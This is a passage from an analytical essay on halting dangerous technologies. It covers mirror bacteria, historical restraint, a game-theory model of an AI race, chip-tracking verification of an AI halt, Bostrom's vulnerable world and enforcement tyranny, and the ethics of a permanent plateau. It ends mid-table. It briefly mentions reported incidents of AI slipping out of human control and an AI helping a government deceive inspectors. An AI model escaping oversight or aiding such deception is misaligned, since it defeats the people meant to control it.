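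As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by law, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The article also says that scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage.

The wider American policy also shows that a halt can affect more research than its supporters intend. Besides mirror organisms, it covers many experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that such broad definitions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

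A halt limited to whole mirror organisms would mean giving up much less. Mirror versions of proteins may make useful drugs because they seem to last longer in the body, and chemists can study them without creating a living cell. But this research, combined with efforts to build ordinary cells from scratch, makes a mirror cell easier to create. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that continued progress could lower the cost of making one and increase the number of people able to try.

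A halt is likely to end sooner when more laboratories are able to break it. For a rough calculation, suppose mirror bacteria become feasible, and each laboratory able to make them has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The halt then has an even chance of lasting about 70 years if there are ten such laboratories, but only about eight months if there are a thousand.

A joint statement quoted by Think Global Health opposes creating mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. The halt is therefore a pause, at least formally, but the article argues that scientists' self-restraint must become lasting policy before the technology is feasible. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as early steps, and says regulating the technologies that make mirror bacteria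 possible will need more discussion. The calculation suggests that such regulation matters more than the code. A code would influence scientists who want to behave responsibly, but only control over the earlier steps would keep the number of capable laboratories small.

### Technologies that people wanted

People gave up most of these technologies when they had little use for them. By contrast, the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of concerns about harm to others. The table gives the three cases the group has investigated, with values from its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

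| Technology | Estimated value lost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards saw little reason to approve them |

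AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by regulation. A company that built a reactor in defiance of safety rules would lose its reputation as well as its license. Regulators also have a strong incentive to refuse permission, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something useful. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Reactors were becoming cheaper with experience until about 1970, when opposition and regulation reduced the number built. Engineers then learned less about building them cheaply, so reactors remained expensive and less attractive to build.

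Norms can also end suddenly. Geoengineering research was largely taboo among climate scientists until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold. And norms may drive work into secret facilities instead of stopping it. One example is the Soviet biological weapons program.

The group's main doubt about its own cases is whether anyone who could have acted would have received the benefits. Cleaner air from nuclear power helps everyone, not just the company that builds the plant. A vaccine maker might not have sold more doses by finishing a month earlier. A technology can therefore be worth trillions to society without giving any one company much incentive to pursue it. A company that expected to keep most of the profit would be harder to restrain.

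### What the successful cases have in common

Maas's broader survey includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that governments started or considered, radiological "death dust", and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving, was introduced in 1733. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because many wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the mills.

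Many of these examples are less relevant to existential risk than they seem, because one country's restraint did not stop others from developing the technology. The Soviet Union canceled an early computer network, but others built the internet. Most countries that considered nuclear weapons did not build them, but nine countries have them today. The United States dropped its plans for a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, but Russia announced one in 2018 and reported a long test flight in 2025.

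Worldwide restraint seems easiest when few people want the technology, good substitutes exist, few groups can develop it, and the facilities it requires are hard to hide. Human cloning meets the first two conditions, and mirror bacteria meet the first three for now. Maas adds that restraint is more likely when development is long and uncertain and yields nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controls the work, and when the public dislikes it. He finds these conditions weaker or absent in AI.

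A technology can be developed even when few countries are capable of building it and the facilities are visible, as happened with nuclear weapons. In 1942, only a few countries could have attempted a bomb, and it required enormous plants. But the United States feared that Germany would get one first, and wanted the bomb so strongly that it finished one within three years.

### Whether selection bias explains the pattern

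These features come from a list of successes. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature for examples of restraint. Maas likewise looked for technologies that people had delayed or abandoned. Neither survey is a random sample of dangerous technologies, so neither can show how often restraint succeeds or which features make it succeed.

To tell whether weak demand makes people more likely to give up a technology, we need to compare the technologies they gave up with those that went ahead. Nobody has counted how many of the technologies that went ahead initially had weak demand. Suppose a survey finds 50 technologies that people gave up, 40 of which had weak demand, and that people went ahead with another 1,000. If demand was initially weak for 800 of the 1,000, people gave up about 5% of technologies with weak demand and about 5% of the others,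 so demand made no difference. If it was initially weak for only 100, people gave up 29% of technologies with weak demand and 1% of the others.

Estimates of how often technologies have been given up can be biased in either direction. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that governments planned but never built. When they do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked. But some of his examples may not involve much restraint. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that gasoline cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Maas describes the longer list behind his survey as a list of candidates, with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was.

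Survivorship bias also affects this record, as it does the record of natural disasters, because it can include only those failed attempts at restraint that humanity survived.

### Delay and lasting relinquishment

| Case | How long it held | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Military firearms in Japan | About 215 years, with many guns still in use | Rearmament under foreign pressure |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 7 months | A planned restart under safety rules |
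| Biological weapons treaty | More than 50 years | Still in force, despite massive Soviet cheating |
| Human reproductive cloning | 29 years since Dolly's announcement | No known violation |
| Heritable genome editing | 3 years after the 2015 summit | A violation, then renewed restraint |
| Mirror bacteria | 2 years since the warning | No known attempt, but nobody yet has the ability |

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the only clear case here of a pause that ended as planned. It is good evidence that a small group of scientists can stop briefly, work out precautions and start again. Human cloning is the best candidate for a technology given up for good, but 29 years is too short to show that the restraint will last.

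The lack of a cloned human birth since 1997 is weak evidence that the taboo will last, judging by the method Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used to bound the extinction rate. If the chance of a first cloned birth had been constant at about 8% a year, there would still have been a one in ten probability of none so far, so the record cannot confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, the taboo would have only an even chance of lasting another nine years. The true rate may be far lower, but it could also rise as scientists get better at cloning monkeys.

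## Whether rivals could agree to stop, and at what cost

Human cloning and mirror bacteria have been fairly easy to leave alone because few people want them. Governments and companies want advanced AI very much, and each has to consider what its rivals will do if it stops. Carlsmith uses a small example to explain why he thinks a race may not be inevitable, though many people conclude that it is.

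Suppose a government puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither side rushes. If people survive a race, the winner dominates the world that follows. If neither side races, the result is somewhere between the worlds the two sides prefer. The rival may hold the same beliefs in reverse, with each side trusting its own engineers more, although they cannot both be right.

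### When holding back is the better choice

Carlsmith does not put numbers on these worlds, but some are needed to work out the best choice. Let extinction be worth 0 to the government, a world it leads 1, a world its rival leads 0.5, and the world in between 0.75. If both rush, suppose each is equally likely to finish first. The government's expected results are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
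|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Government rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The government does better by rushing if the rival rushes, but by holding back if the rival holds back, because rushing would then raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does, so both rush even though both would prefer that neither did.

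A stag hunt can still end in a race. With these values, the government should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will. If leaders on both sides insist that the other will cheat, both may rush and prove each other right. But it is easier to make an agreement work in a stag hunt, since it only has to reassure each side that the other will hold back.

Racing may also be more dangerous than the table assumes. If each project could destroy humanity independently of the other, the risk when both rush would be 80%. Rushing against a rushing rival would then be worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 from holding back, so the government would do better to hold back whatever its rival does.

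### Beliefs that bring back the race

Small changes in what the government believes can make rushing the better choice even when its rival holds back. Each row below changes one belief in the original example.

| Changed belief | Value of holding back if the rival does | Value of rushing if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A world led by the rival is as bad as extinction, and the world in between is worth 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
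| Going slowly reduces the risk only to 40% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| The risk is 5% whoever builds the AI and however fast | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Under the first two beliefs, rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still prefer a binding agreement to a race, so good enforcement could prevent the race. A government with the third belief would gain nothing from an agreement even if everyone kept to it, so inspections would not help. Carlsmith therefore considers lack of political will the main obstacle to serious restraint, since leaders will not care how to verify a halt until they believe in the danger.

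### Keeping track of the chips

Most proposals for verification focus on hardware, because chips are much easier to find than ideas. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, in data centers that use a great deal of power. Very few companies can make the chips, and those companies depend on ASML's machines.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require members to locate existing AI chips, gather them where inspectors could monitor them, and track new ones as factories made them. It would also limit the total computation used to train a model and control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because the drafters think reliable checks probably require it.

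*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, which might be hard to detect. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. AI hardware would report how much computation it had done directly to the agency. Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to advanced chips, while members could get technical help.

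Simpler ways of verifying an agreement might work too. Ord points out that when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their bomber fleets, bombers were sawn in half and left on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. He suggests that rivals could similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips. He complains that many people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it.

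### What inspectors could miss

Counting chips becomes less useful as training requires less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months. If that continues, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about three chips ten years from now. Even if a halt slowed progress to a quarter of that speed, the model would take about 7,400 chips by then.

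Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well. Restrictions on research are much harder to check, because a few researchers with a modest number of chips leave little for an inspector to find. Carlsmith imagines a case where the United States is confident that China is building no new data centers but can't rule out a secret state program improving algorithms on chips the inspectors missed. The Soviet Union hid a far larger program, for biological weapons, after signing a treaty that banned them.

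If AI systems doubled the speed of this research, a secret program with 1% of the leader's computing power could match the halted frontier in just over two years instead of four and a half. Suspicion alone could also undo the agreement. Each government might run a secret program because it expected the others to, even if all of them thought the technology could kill everyone.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes further obstacles to verification. Developers might spread training across many sites, and AI chips are hard to define. A very capable AI might also help a government deceive inspectors.

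Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps somewhat longer. He doubts it could stay confident for decades. If he is right, hardware controls are much better suited to a pause than to relinquishment.

A member might also expel the inspectors and restart openly. The others could then threaten to attack its data centers with computer viruses or bombs. Carlsmith suggests building approved centers where such attacks would be easy. He cites a related proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), who hope that countries' threats to sabotage each other's AI projects will restrain them all. Carlsmith finds this dangerously unstable, partly because countries might learn to defend themselves. An attack could also start a war between great powers, one of the dangers that already make waiting risky.

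Rivals may find it easier to agree to stop everything than to agree on how to start again. Within one country, a regulator that doesn't compete with a company can examine its secret methods and decide whether its next model is safe. The United States and China have no equally neutral judge. If an international body needed to see American methods, Washington would expect them to leak to Beijing, where they could speed up any secret program.

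### Where governments stood in late 2026

By September 2026, AI had become a major topic at the UN General Assembly. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) attributes this to warnings from company insiders and incidents in which AI had slipped out of human control. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, describes the main positions:

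- Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control.
- Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI.
- President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.
- The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked the Security Council for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

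None of these was a commitment to stop, and campaigners wanted much more. Aguirre called for every country to license AI developers and halt the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other organizations, also asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another "warning shot". The American bill that Barrett described would ban it permanently, but only within the United States.

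Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that efforts to set firm rules on autonomous weapons failed in Geneva in November, and that countries agreed only to keep talking for two more years. Failure on this narrower subject is discouraging for anyone hoping for a quick treaty on superintelligence. But the comparison is imperfect, because an army can use armed drones without endangering its own country's survival, while in Carlsmith's example even the winner of the race faces a 50% risk of extinction.

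Ord was more hopeful, arguing in July 2026 that the United States and China could eventually agree to ban superintelligence. He thinks skeptics wrongly assume that the danger will always seem abstract. If AI improves gradually, he expects leaders to see what existing systems can do and fear for their own families and countries. He also considers racing a poor strategy, because a country about to gain the power to neutralize its rival's nuclear weapons would give that rival a strong reason to attack first.

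Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because development would restart only if society found a compelling reason to lift the ban. He accepts that this could backfire if many developers stopped just below the limit, ready to race when the ban ended. But he thinks a long moratorium could become normal and discourage investors from betting on superintelligence, which would make the ban easier to maintain.

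His argument depends on the danger becoming obvious in time. Ord warns that AI systems doing AI research could produce five years of progress in one, without the smaller failures that might alarm governments. He also thinks an immediate deal on such research may be harder to reach than an eventual ban on superintelligence. Governments might therefore fail to restrict this research and miss the warning his argument depends on.

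### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Halting AI is part of the broader problem of how humanity could survive any technology too dangerous to leave uncontrolled. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball, which nobody could put back, would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

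The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make civilization's devastation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and the world cannot reliably stop states from acting against the common good. People also have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

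Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half for over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology ever threatened human extinction. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could try to suppress the discovery, but scientists elsewhere would make it again. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. In reality, nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He considers this luck, because nobody knew it before doing the research.

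He finds a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising". Invention would have to almost stop everywhere, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He supports narrower limits, such as discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to produce. He still favors differential technological development, but it is not enough if attackers will always have the advantage.

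Changing people's motives would not do much either. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might reduce the risk from such easy weapons by only 5 or 10%, because a few of those remaining could be enough. He therefore turns to policing. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If 8,000 people each made one attempt a year, and a single success could end civilization, police would have to stop all but about one in 800,000 attempts to keep the risk at 1% a year.

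To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI flags suspicious behavior, and officers decide whether to intervene. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

One state that refused to monitor its people could put everyone in danger, so policing within countries would not be enough. States might also take terrible risks themselves. Bostrom imagines that calculations before the first atomic test had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that scientists needed ten more years to settle the question. American leaders might still have gone ahead because they feared Germany would not wait. He thinks leaders could face a similar choice in a race to superintelligence, and that only effective global governance could reliably prevent such races.

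Bostrom thinks that with strong enough policing and global governance, people could safely continue inventing even if the vulnerable world hypothesis were true, so his argument is not mainly a case for halting technology. But a halt that had to last for decades might need similar powers.

### Whether the enforcer could become a tyrant

Those powers could produce the permanent dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2008), estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday could help create one. People who want countries to unite against threats to humanity, he wrote, should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat".

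Caplan explained in Econlib (2005) why a world government could be much harder to escape. Totalitarian leaders need successors who still believe in the system. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose those successors to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that such a government's victims would have nowhere else to go.

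Bostrom admits that a world government could be a single point of failure, and that even an unused surveillance system would be "turnkey totalitarianism". But he says designers could require several independent groups to agree before anyone used the system, and could hide information that officials did not need. He leaves open how likely these safeguards are to work. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic after an attack, and thinks the system might be worth having even if it raised the overall risk of tyranny.

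*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that a government this powerful would want dangerous technologies for itself, including the AI that runs the surveillance and weapons to put down revolts. A commenter answers that Bostrom discusses the downsides and would agree that totalitarianism is a grave danger. That defense of Bostrom is fair, but it does not explain how anyone would stop the government from building what it forbids everyone else to build.

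Repression might also create more enemies of humanity. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If surveillance stopped 90% of attacks but made ten times as many people attempt them, just as many attacks would succeed. Ćirković's main example is fictional, so it is little evidence of how large the effect would be. He would rather map possible technologies in advance and leave the dangerous ones undeveloped. That would need less surveillance, but attackers could also use the map to find dangerous technologies.

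A halt on AI might require far less control than Bostrom's panopticon. Inspecting a limited number of large data centers is closer to inspecting nuclear plants than to watching everyone at home. Carlsmith finds even this somewhat frightening, but much less so than the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model fell from 100,000 to three, inspectors who began with data centers might end up searching offices and homes. The threat to freedom could therefore grow as the halt continued.

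It also matters who enforces a halt. In the United States, aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, so they can stop a company without gaining its technology. Carlsmith worries most about plans that put all AI development into one project, or let one country use AI-powered military strength to control everyone else. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, adding expiry dates and requiring openness. He also notes that an unrestrained race could itself concentrate power in one company or country. But if democracies observed a halt more faithfully than dictatorships did, they could lose their lead and help a dictatorship to dominate.

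*Stable totalitarianism* accepts that someone could capture a monitoring system set up to prevent catastrophe, but argues that this is not particularly likely, because a would-be world dictator would face serious technical problems and resistance from citizens and other countries. The more a halt reduces the risk of extinction, the more risk of tyranny it can justify. Suppose lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction. If a halt cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 10%, as in Carlsmith's example, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of lasting tyranny from enforcing it stayed below about 44%. If it cut the risk only from 10% to 5%, that limit would be just over 5%.

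## What is lost if the halt never ends

Suppose a halt is permanent, but no tyrant takes over, and ten billion people live in peace and comfort with roughly today's technology until some catastrophe kills them all. People who agree about every risk can still disagree about whether this plateau would be a tragedy, because they disagree about what makes a future good.

Their answers determine how much danger is worth accepting to avoid the plateau. Let u again be the value of the world without the technology, as a share of the full future. If extinction is worth nothing and success leads to the full future, running a transition risk of p is better than halting forever when

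p < 1 − u

The calculations for permanent pauses used 5% and 50% for u. Depending on the ethical view, u could be almost zero or more than 100%.

### How many lives a plateau would contain

If everyone lived for 100 years, a steady population of ten billion would have 100 million births a year. At a constant background hazard of h per year, the plateau would last 1/h years on average.

| Background hazard | Average length of the plateau | Lives it would contain |
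|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 years | 100 billion |
| 1 in 45,000 a year | 45,000 years | 4.5 trillion |
| 1 in 870,000 a year | 870,000 years | 87 trillion |

Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, so at a hazard of 0.1% a year the plateau would only double the number of people who ever live.

Estimates for a more advanced civilization are far larger. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites Jason Matheny's low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives if humanity stays on Earth. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of such reasoning, lists others in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate 10¹⁸ lives for an Earth-bound future that includes digital people, and Bostrom estimates 10⁵⁸ if computers throughout the universe simulate human minds. The largest numbers matter only if simulated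 people would be conscious, and nobody knows whether they would be.

Even Matheny's figure is 100,000 times the number of lives on the shortest plateau in the table, and about 115 times the number on the longest. But a population of ten billion would reach that figure, 10¹⁶ lives, if it lasted 100 million years. The plateau falls short because it ends too soon, not because it has too few people at any one time.

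Better institutions could make the plateau last longer. Permanently halving the annual existential risk would extend the shortest plateau from 1,000 years to 2,000. A temporary reduction would achieve much less. Harris, summarizing Thorstad's argument, explains that eliminating all risk for one century adds at most a century of life if the later risk stays the same, so 1,000 years would become at most 1,100. To last 100 million years on average, humanity would need an annual risk of 1 in 100 million. Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes alone works out at 1 in a million a year, and with technology halted, nobody would be developing a way to stop them.

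### Total, average and person-affecting views

Total utilitarians judge a future by the sum of the well-being in it. If lives on the plateau are as good as lives after a successful transition, then u is the ratio of the two numbers of lives. Using Matheny's 10¹⁶, a total utilitarian should prefer a transition with a 99.1% risk of extinction to a permanent halt at the lowest background hazard. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, they should prefer even a transition with a 99.999% risk. This shows only how bad a total utilitarian must think a permanent halt would be. It would be a terrible reason to build anything today, because a delay of a few decades loses very little value on the same view.

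On the average view, a future is better if the average well-being of everyone who ever lives is higher. Suppose past lives were half as good as lives on the plateau, and lives after a successful transition would be twice as good. At the lowest hazard, people on the plateau would outnumber everyone before them so heavily that the overall average would be close to 1, the level on the plateau. Success would raise it to about 2, while extinction now would leave it at 0.5. Going ahead is then better than a permanent halt if

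(1 − p) × 2 + p × 0.5 > 1

which means a risk below about 67%. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the plateau would probably be too short to raise the average as much, so the limit rises to about 87%. If lives after the transition were only 10% better than on the plateau, the limit at the lowest hazard would be 17%. It would make no difference whether success led to 10¹⁶ people or 10⁵⁸.

On a person-affecting view, the loss is instead the cures and extra years of life that people now alive would miss. Once the last of them dies, no further loss counts, so they lose no more from a permanent halt than from one that lasts about 120 years. Bostrom's simple test therefore gives the same limit as before, which is 97% if success would add 1,400 years of life.

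### When a larger future is not much better, or is worse

Some people think that value has an upper limit, so that after enough good lives, further ones add almost nothing. Suppose N future lives are worth 1 − exp(−N/K), where 1 is the most that any future could be worth and K is a trillion. The first trillion lives then provide 63% of all possible value, and the next trillion provide 23%. Averaging over the uncertain length of the plateau gives

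u = M / (M + K)

where M is the average number of lives on the plateau. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, M is 100 billion and u is about 9%, so a transition risk of up to 91% is better than a permanent halt. At 1 in 870,000, M is 87 trillion and u is about 99%, so the limit is only 1.1%. The choice of a trillion is arbitrary. But with any limit of this kind, a civilization that expects to last long enough has little to gain from gambling on a larger future.

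A large future might also be bad, for example if it contained enormous numbers of suffering digital minds. If a bad future would be as bad as a good one would be good, a total utilitarian who thinks the bad one is more than 50% likely should prefer the plateau even to a transition with no risk of extinction. If the bad future would be ten times as bad, a chance of about 9% is enough. Just below these thresholds, the advice reverses. If the good and bad futures are equal in scale and the bad one has a 49% chance, Matheny's figure would still justify accepting a 99.95% risk of extinction to escape the shortest plateau. So many lives are at stake that the choice depends almost entirely on whether they are more likely to be good or bad, which is very hard to predict.

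| View | Highest transition risk worth accepting to avoid a permanent halt, at 0.1% a year | The same, at 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, with 10¹⁶ lives after success | 99.999% | 99.1% |
| Average view, with lives twice as good after success | 87% | 67% |
| Average view, with lives 10% better after success | 66% | 17% |
| Person-affecting view, with 1,400 more years of life | 97% | 97% |
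| Upper limit on value, with K at a trillion | 91% | 1.1% |
| Total utilitarianism, if a large future is more likely to be bad than equally good | None | None |

Someone who is unsure which view is right can average the value that each view puts on an outcome, weighted by how likely the view is to be correct. Cremer and Kemp object that total utilitarianism then tends to outweigh the other views, because it puts enormous value on large populations. Giving every view the same scale, from extinction at 0 to the best future at 1, avoids this. On that scale, someone who thought total utilitarianism had a 30% chance of being right, and an upper limit on value a 70% chance, would accept a risk of up to about 30% at the lowest hazard. But choosing the common scale is an ethical decision, and philosophers disagree about how to make it.

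### Why extinction would be bad

Reasons to avoid extinction may or may not also be reasons to avoid a plateau. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates Going Extinct, the process in which people die, from Being Extinct, the condition afterward. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction can be bad only for these reasons, so humanity's disappearance would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

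Torres holds a view of this kind, as does the philosopher Jan Narveson, who concludes that people have no duty to keep humanity going. If it is no loss for humanity to have no descendants, it can hardly be a loss for a comfortable humanity to have ten billion at a time instead of trillions. The illness and early death that new medicine would have prevented could still count against the plateau.

On further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad in itself. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between the deaths of 99% and 100% of humanity is much greater than the difference between peace and the deaths of 99%, since the last 1% takes the whole future with it. But people who hold further-loss views disagree about what that future is for, and so about the plateau:

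- Transhumanists, who want people to become something greater than human, would lose nearly everything they hope for.
- Some philosophers think humanity has unfinished business, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. A halt to all research would leave it unfinished, but a halt to one technology might not.
- Others value humanity because it may be the only species in the universe that can act on moral reasons. People on the plateau could do that as well as anyone.

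Hans Jonas belongs with the last group because he thought our duty was to preserve beings capable of responsibility. His axiom against gambling with humanity's existence would allow a permanent plateau and forbid taking any existential risk to move beyond it.

Torres also describes pro-extinctionists, who think it would be better if humanity did not exist. Most of them reject killing people to bring this about. They would presumably see the plateau as the lesser evil, because a failed transition would kill billions of people against their will, and a successful one might create far more lives than the plateau could.

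### Whether stagnation is a catastrophe by definition

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom classed permanent stagnation as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe, along with extinction. It covers any future in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", which he defined as economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum achievable. Civilization might collapse and never recover, collapse repeatedly, or level off. A peaceful society that permanently halted its technology below that maximum would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, even if its people were happy.

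Cremer and Kemp imagine humans living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts this future in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war, which they think many people would find absurd. In Current Affairs, Torres makes a similar complaint about the word "potential" in definitions of existential risk, arguing that it stands for a particular program that includes subduing nature, settling the universe and replacing humans with a "posthuman" species.

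Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace this to the origins of the field, whose first wave they describe as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Others want something closer to the plateau. The philosopher Rupert Read suggests in The Conversation that wise long-term planning might require "the deliberate reduction of our techno-power", because ecological disaster could threaten humanity's survival. He wants local communities and democratic control over which technologies people develop, and he thinks restraint would help fulfill humanity's potential.

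One reply is that calling two outcomes existential catastrophes does not make them equally bad. A billion years at ten billion people would contain 10¹⁷ lives, ten times Matheny's estimate for an Earth-bound humanity, and anyone who values lives should greatly prefer that to extinction. This is a fair point about what the term means, but a total utilitarian who expects digital people to fill the universe with 10⁵⁸ lives would still consider the two outcomes almost equally bad, because 10¹⁷ is practically nothing by comparison.

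A better reply starts from Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under that definition, a halt is a catastrophe only if people can no longer choose to end it. If humanity stayed on Earth with its present technology because each generation preferred to, and any generation could change its mind, it would have used its potential in one way and lost none of it. If people could no longer end the halt, because they had lost the skills or could not remove its enforcers, later generations would be stuck with a decision they had no part in. Even someone who favors the plateau can see why that is a loss. This reply requires giving up part of Bostrom's classification, because he included leveling off whether or not people chose it.

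Cremer and Kemp doubt that Ord's definition is as neutral as it looks. His long reflection begins only once humanity is safe, but people can't know that their potential is safe before they have decided what it consists of. Cremer and Kemp also ask why a permanent return to foraging must count as an existential catastrophe for people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality. They accept that almost nobody wants extinction or a nuclear winter, but they think that beyond such cases a supposedly neutral definition can hide values that Bostrom at least states openly in his. They note that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They acknowledge that unpopularity doesn't make a theory false, but it does raise the question of who should decide for everyone.

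Whether a halt reduces existential risk can depend on whether a permanent plateau counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose going ahead now carries a 10% risk of extinction. A halt carries a 1% risk while it lasts and has a 30% chance of never ending, but if it does end, the technology will be safe. The halt raises the risk from 10% to about 31% if a permanent plateau counts, but lowers it to 1% if it does not, at least until some later catastrophe ends the plateau. In expected value, the halt is better if the plateau is worth more than about 70% of the full future.

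Cremer and Kemp recommend studying extinction risk separately from the ethics of different kinds of society. This is clearly good advice for decisions about a halt. If an analyst reports a 1% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of a permanent plateau, readers can apply their own value of u. Combining the two into a single figure of 31% assumes that u is zero.

The billion-year plateau works much better as a thought experiment than as a forecast. To have even a 50% chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an annual hazard of about 1 in 1.4 billion, some 1,700 times lower than 1 in 870,000. A world that stayed peaceful for even a million years would be very lucky. People who want a sustainable Earth for a billion years therefore have their own reason to keep developing at least some protective technology.

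### When progress only brings the end forward

Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, finds a gap in the usual argument that a world which keeps advancing does better than one which stops. If life keeps getting better, making all progress happen a year earlier seems to make every later year better than it would have been. But humanity's future will end at some point, and the benefit depends on whether progress also makes that end come sooner.

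Suppose the future has five periods, with a quality of life of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. Now suppose all progress moves forward by one period.

| What determines the end | Quality of life in each period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change to progress | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| Progress comes one period sooner, and the end is on a fixed date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
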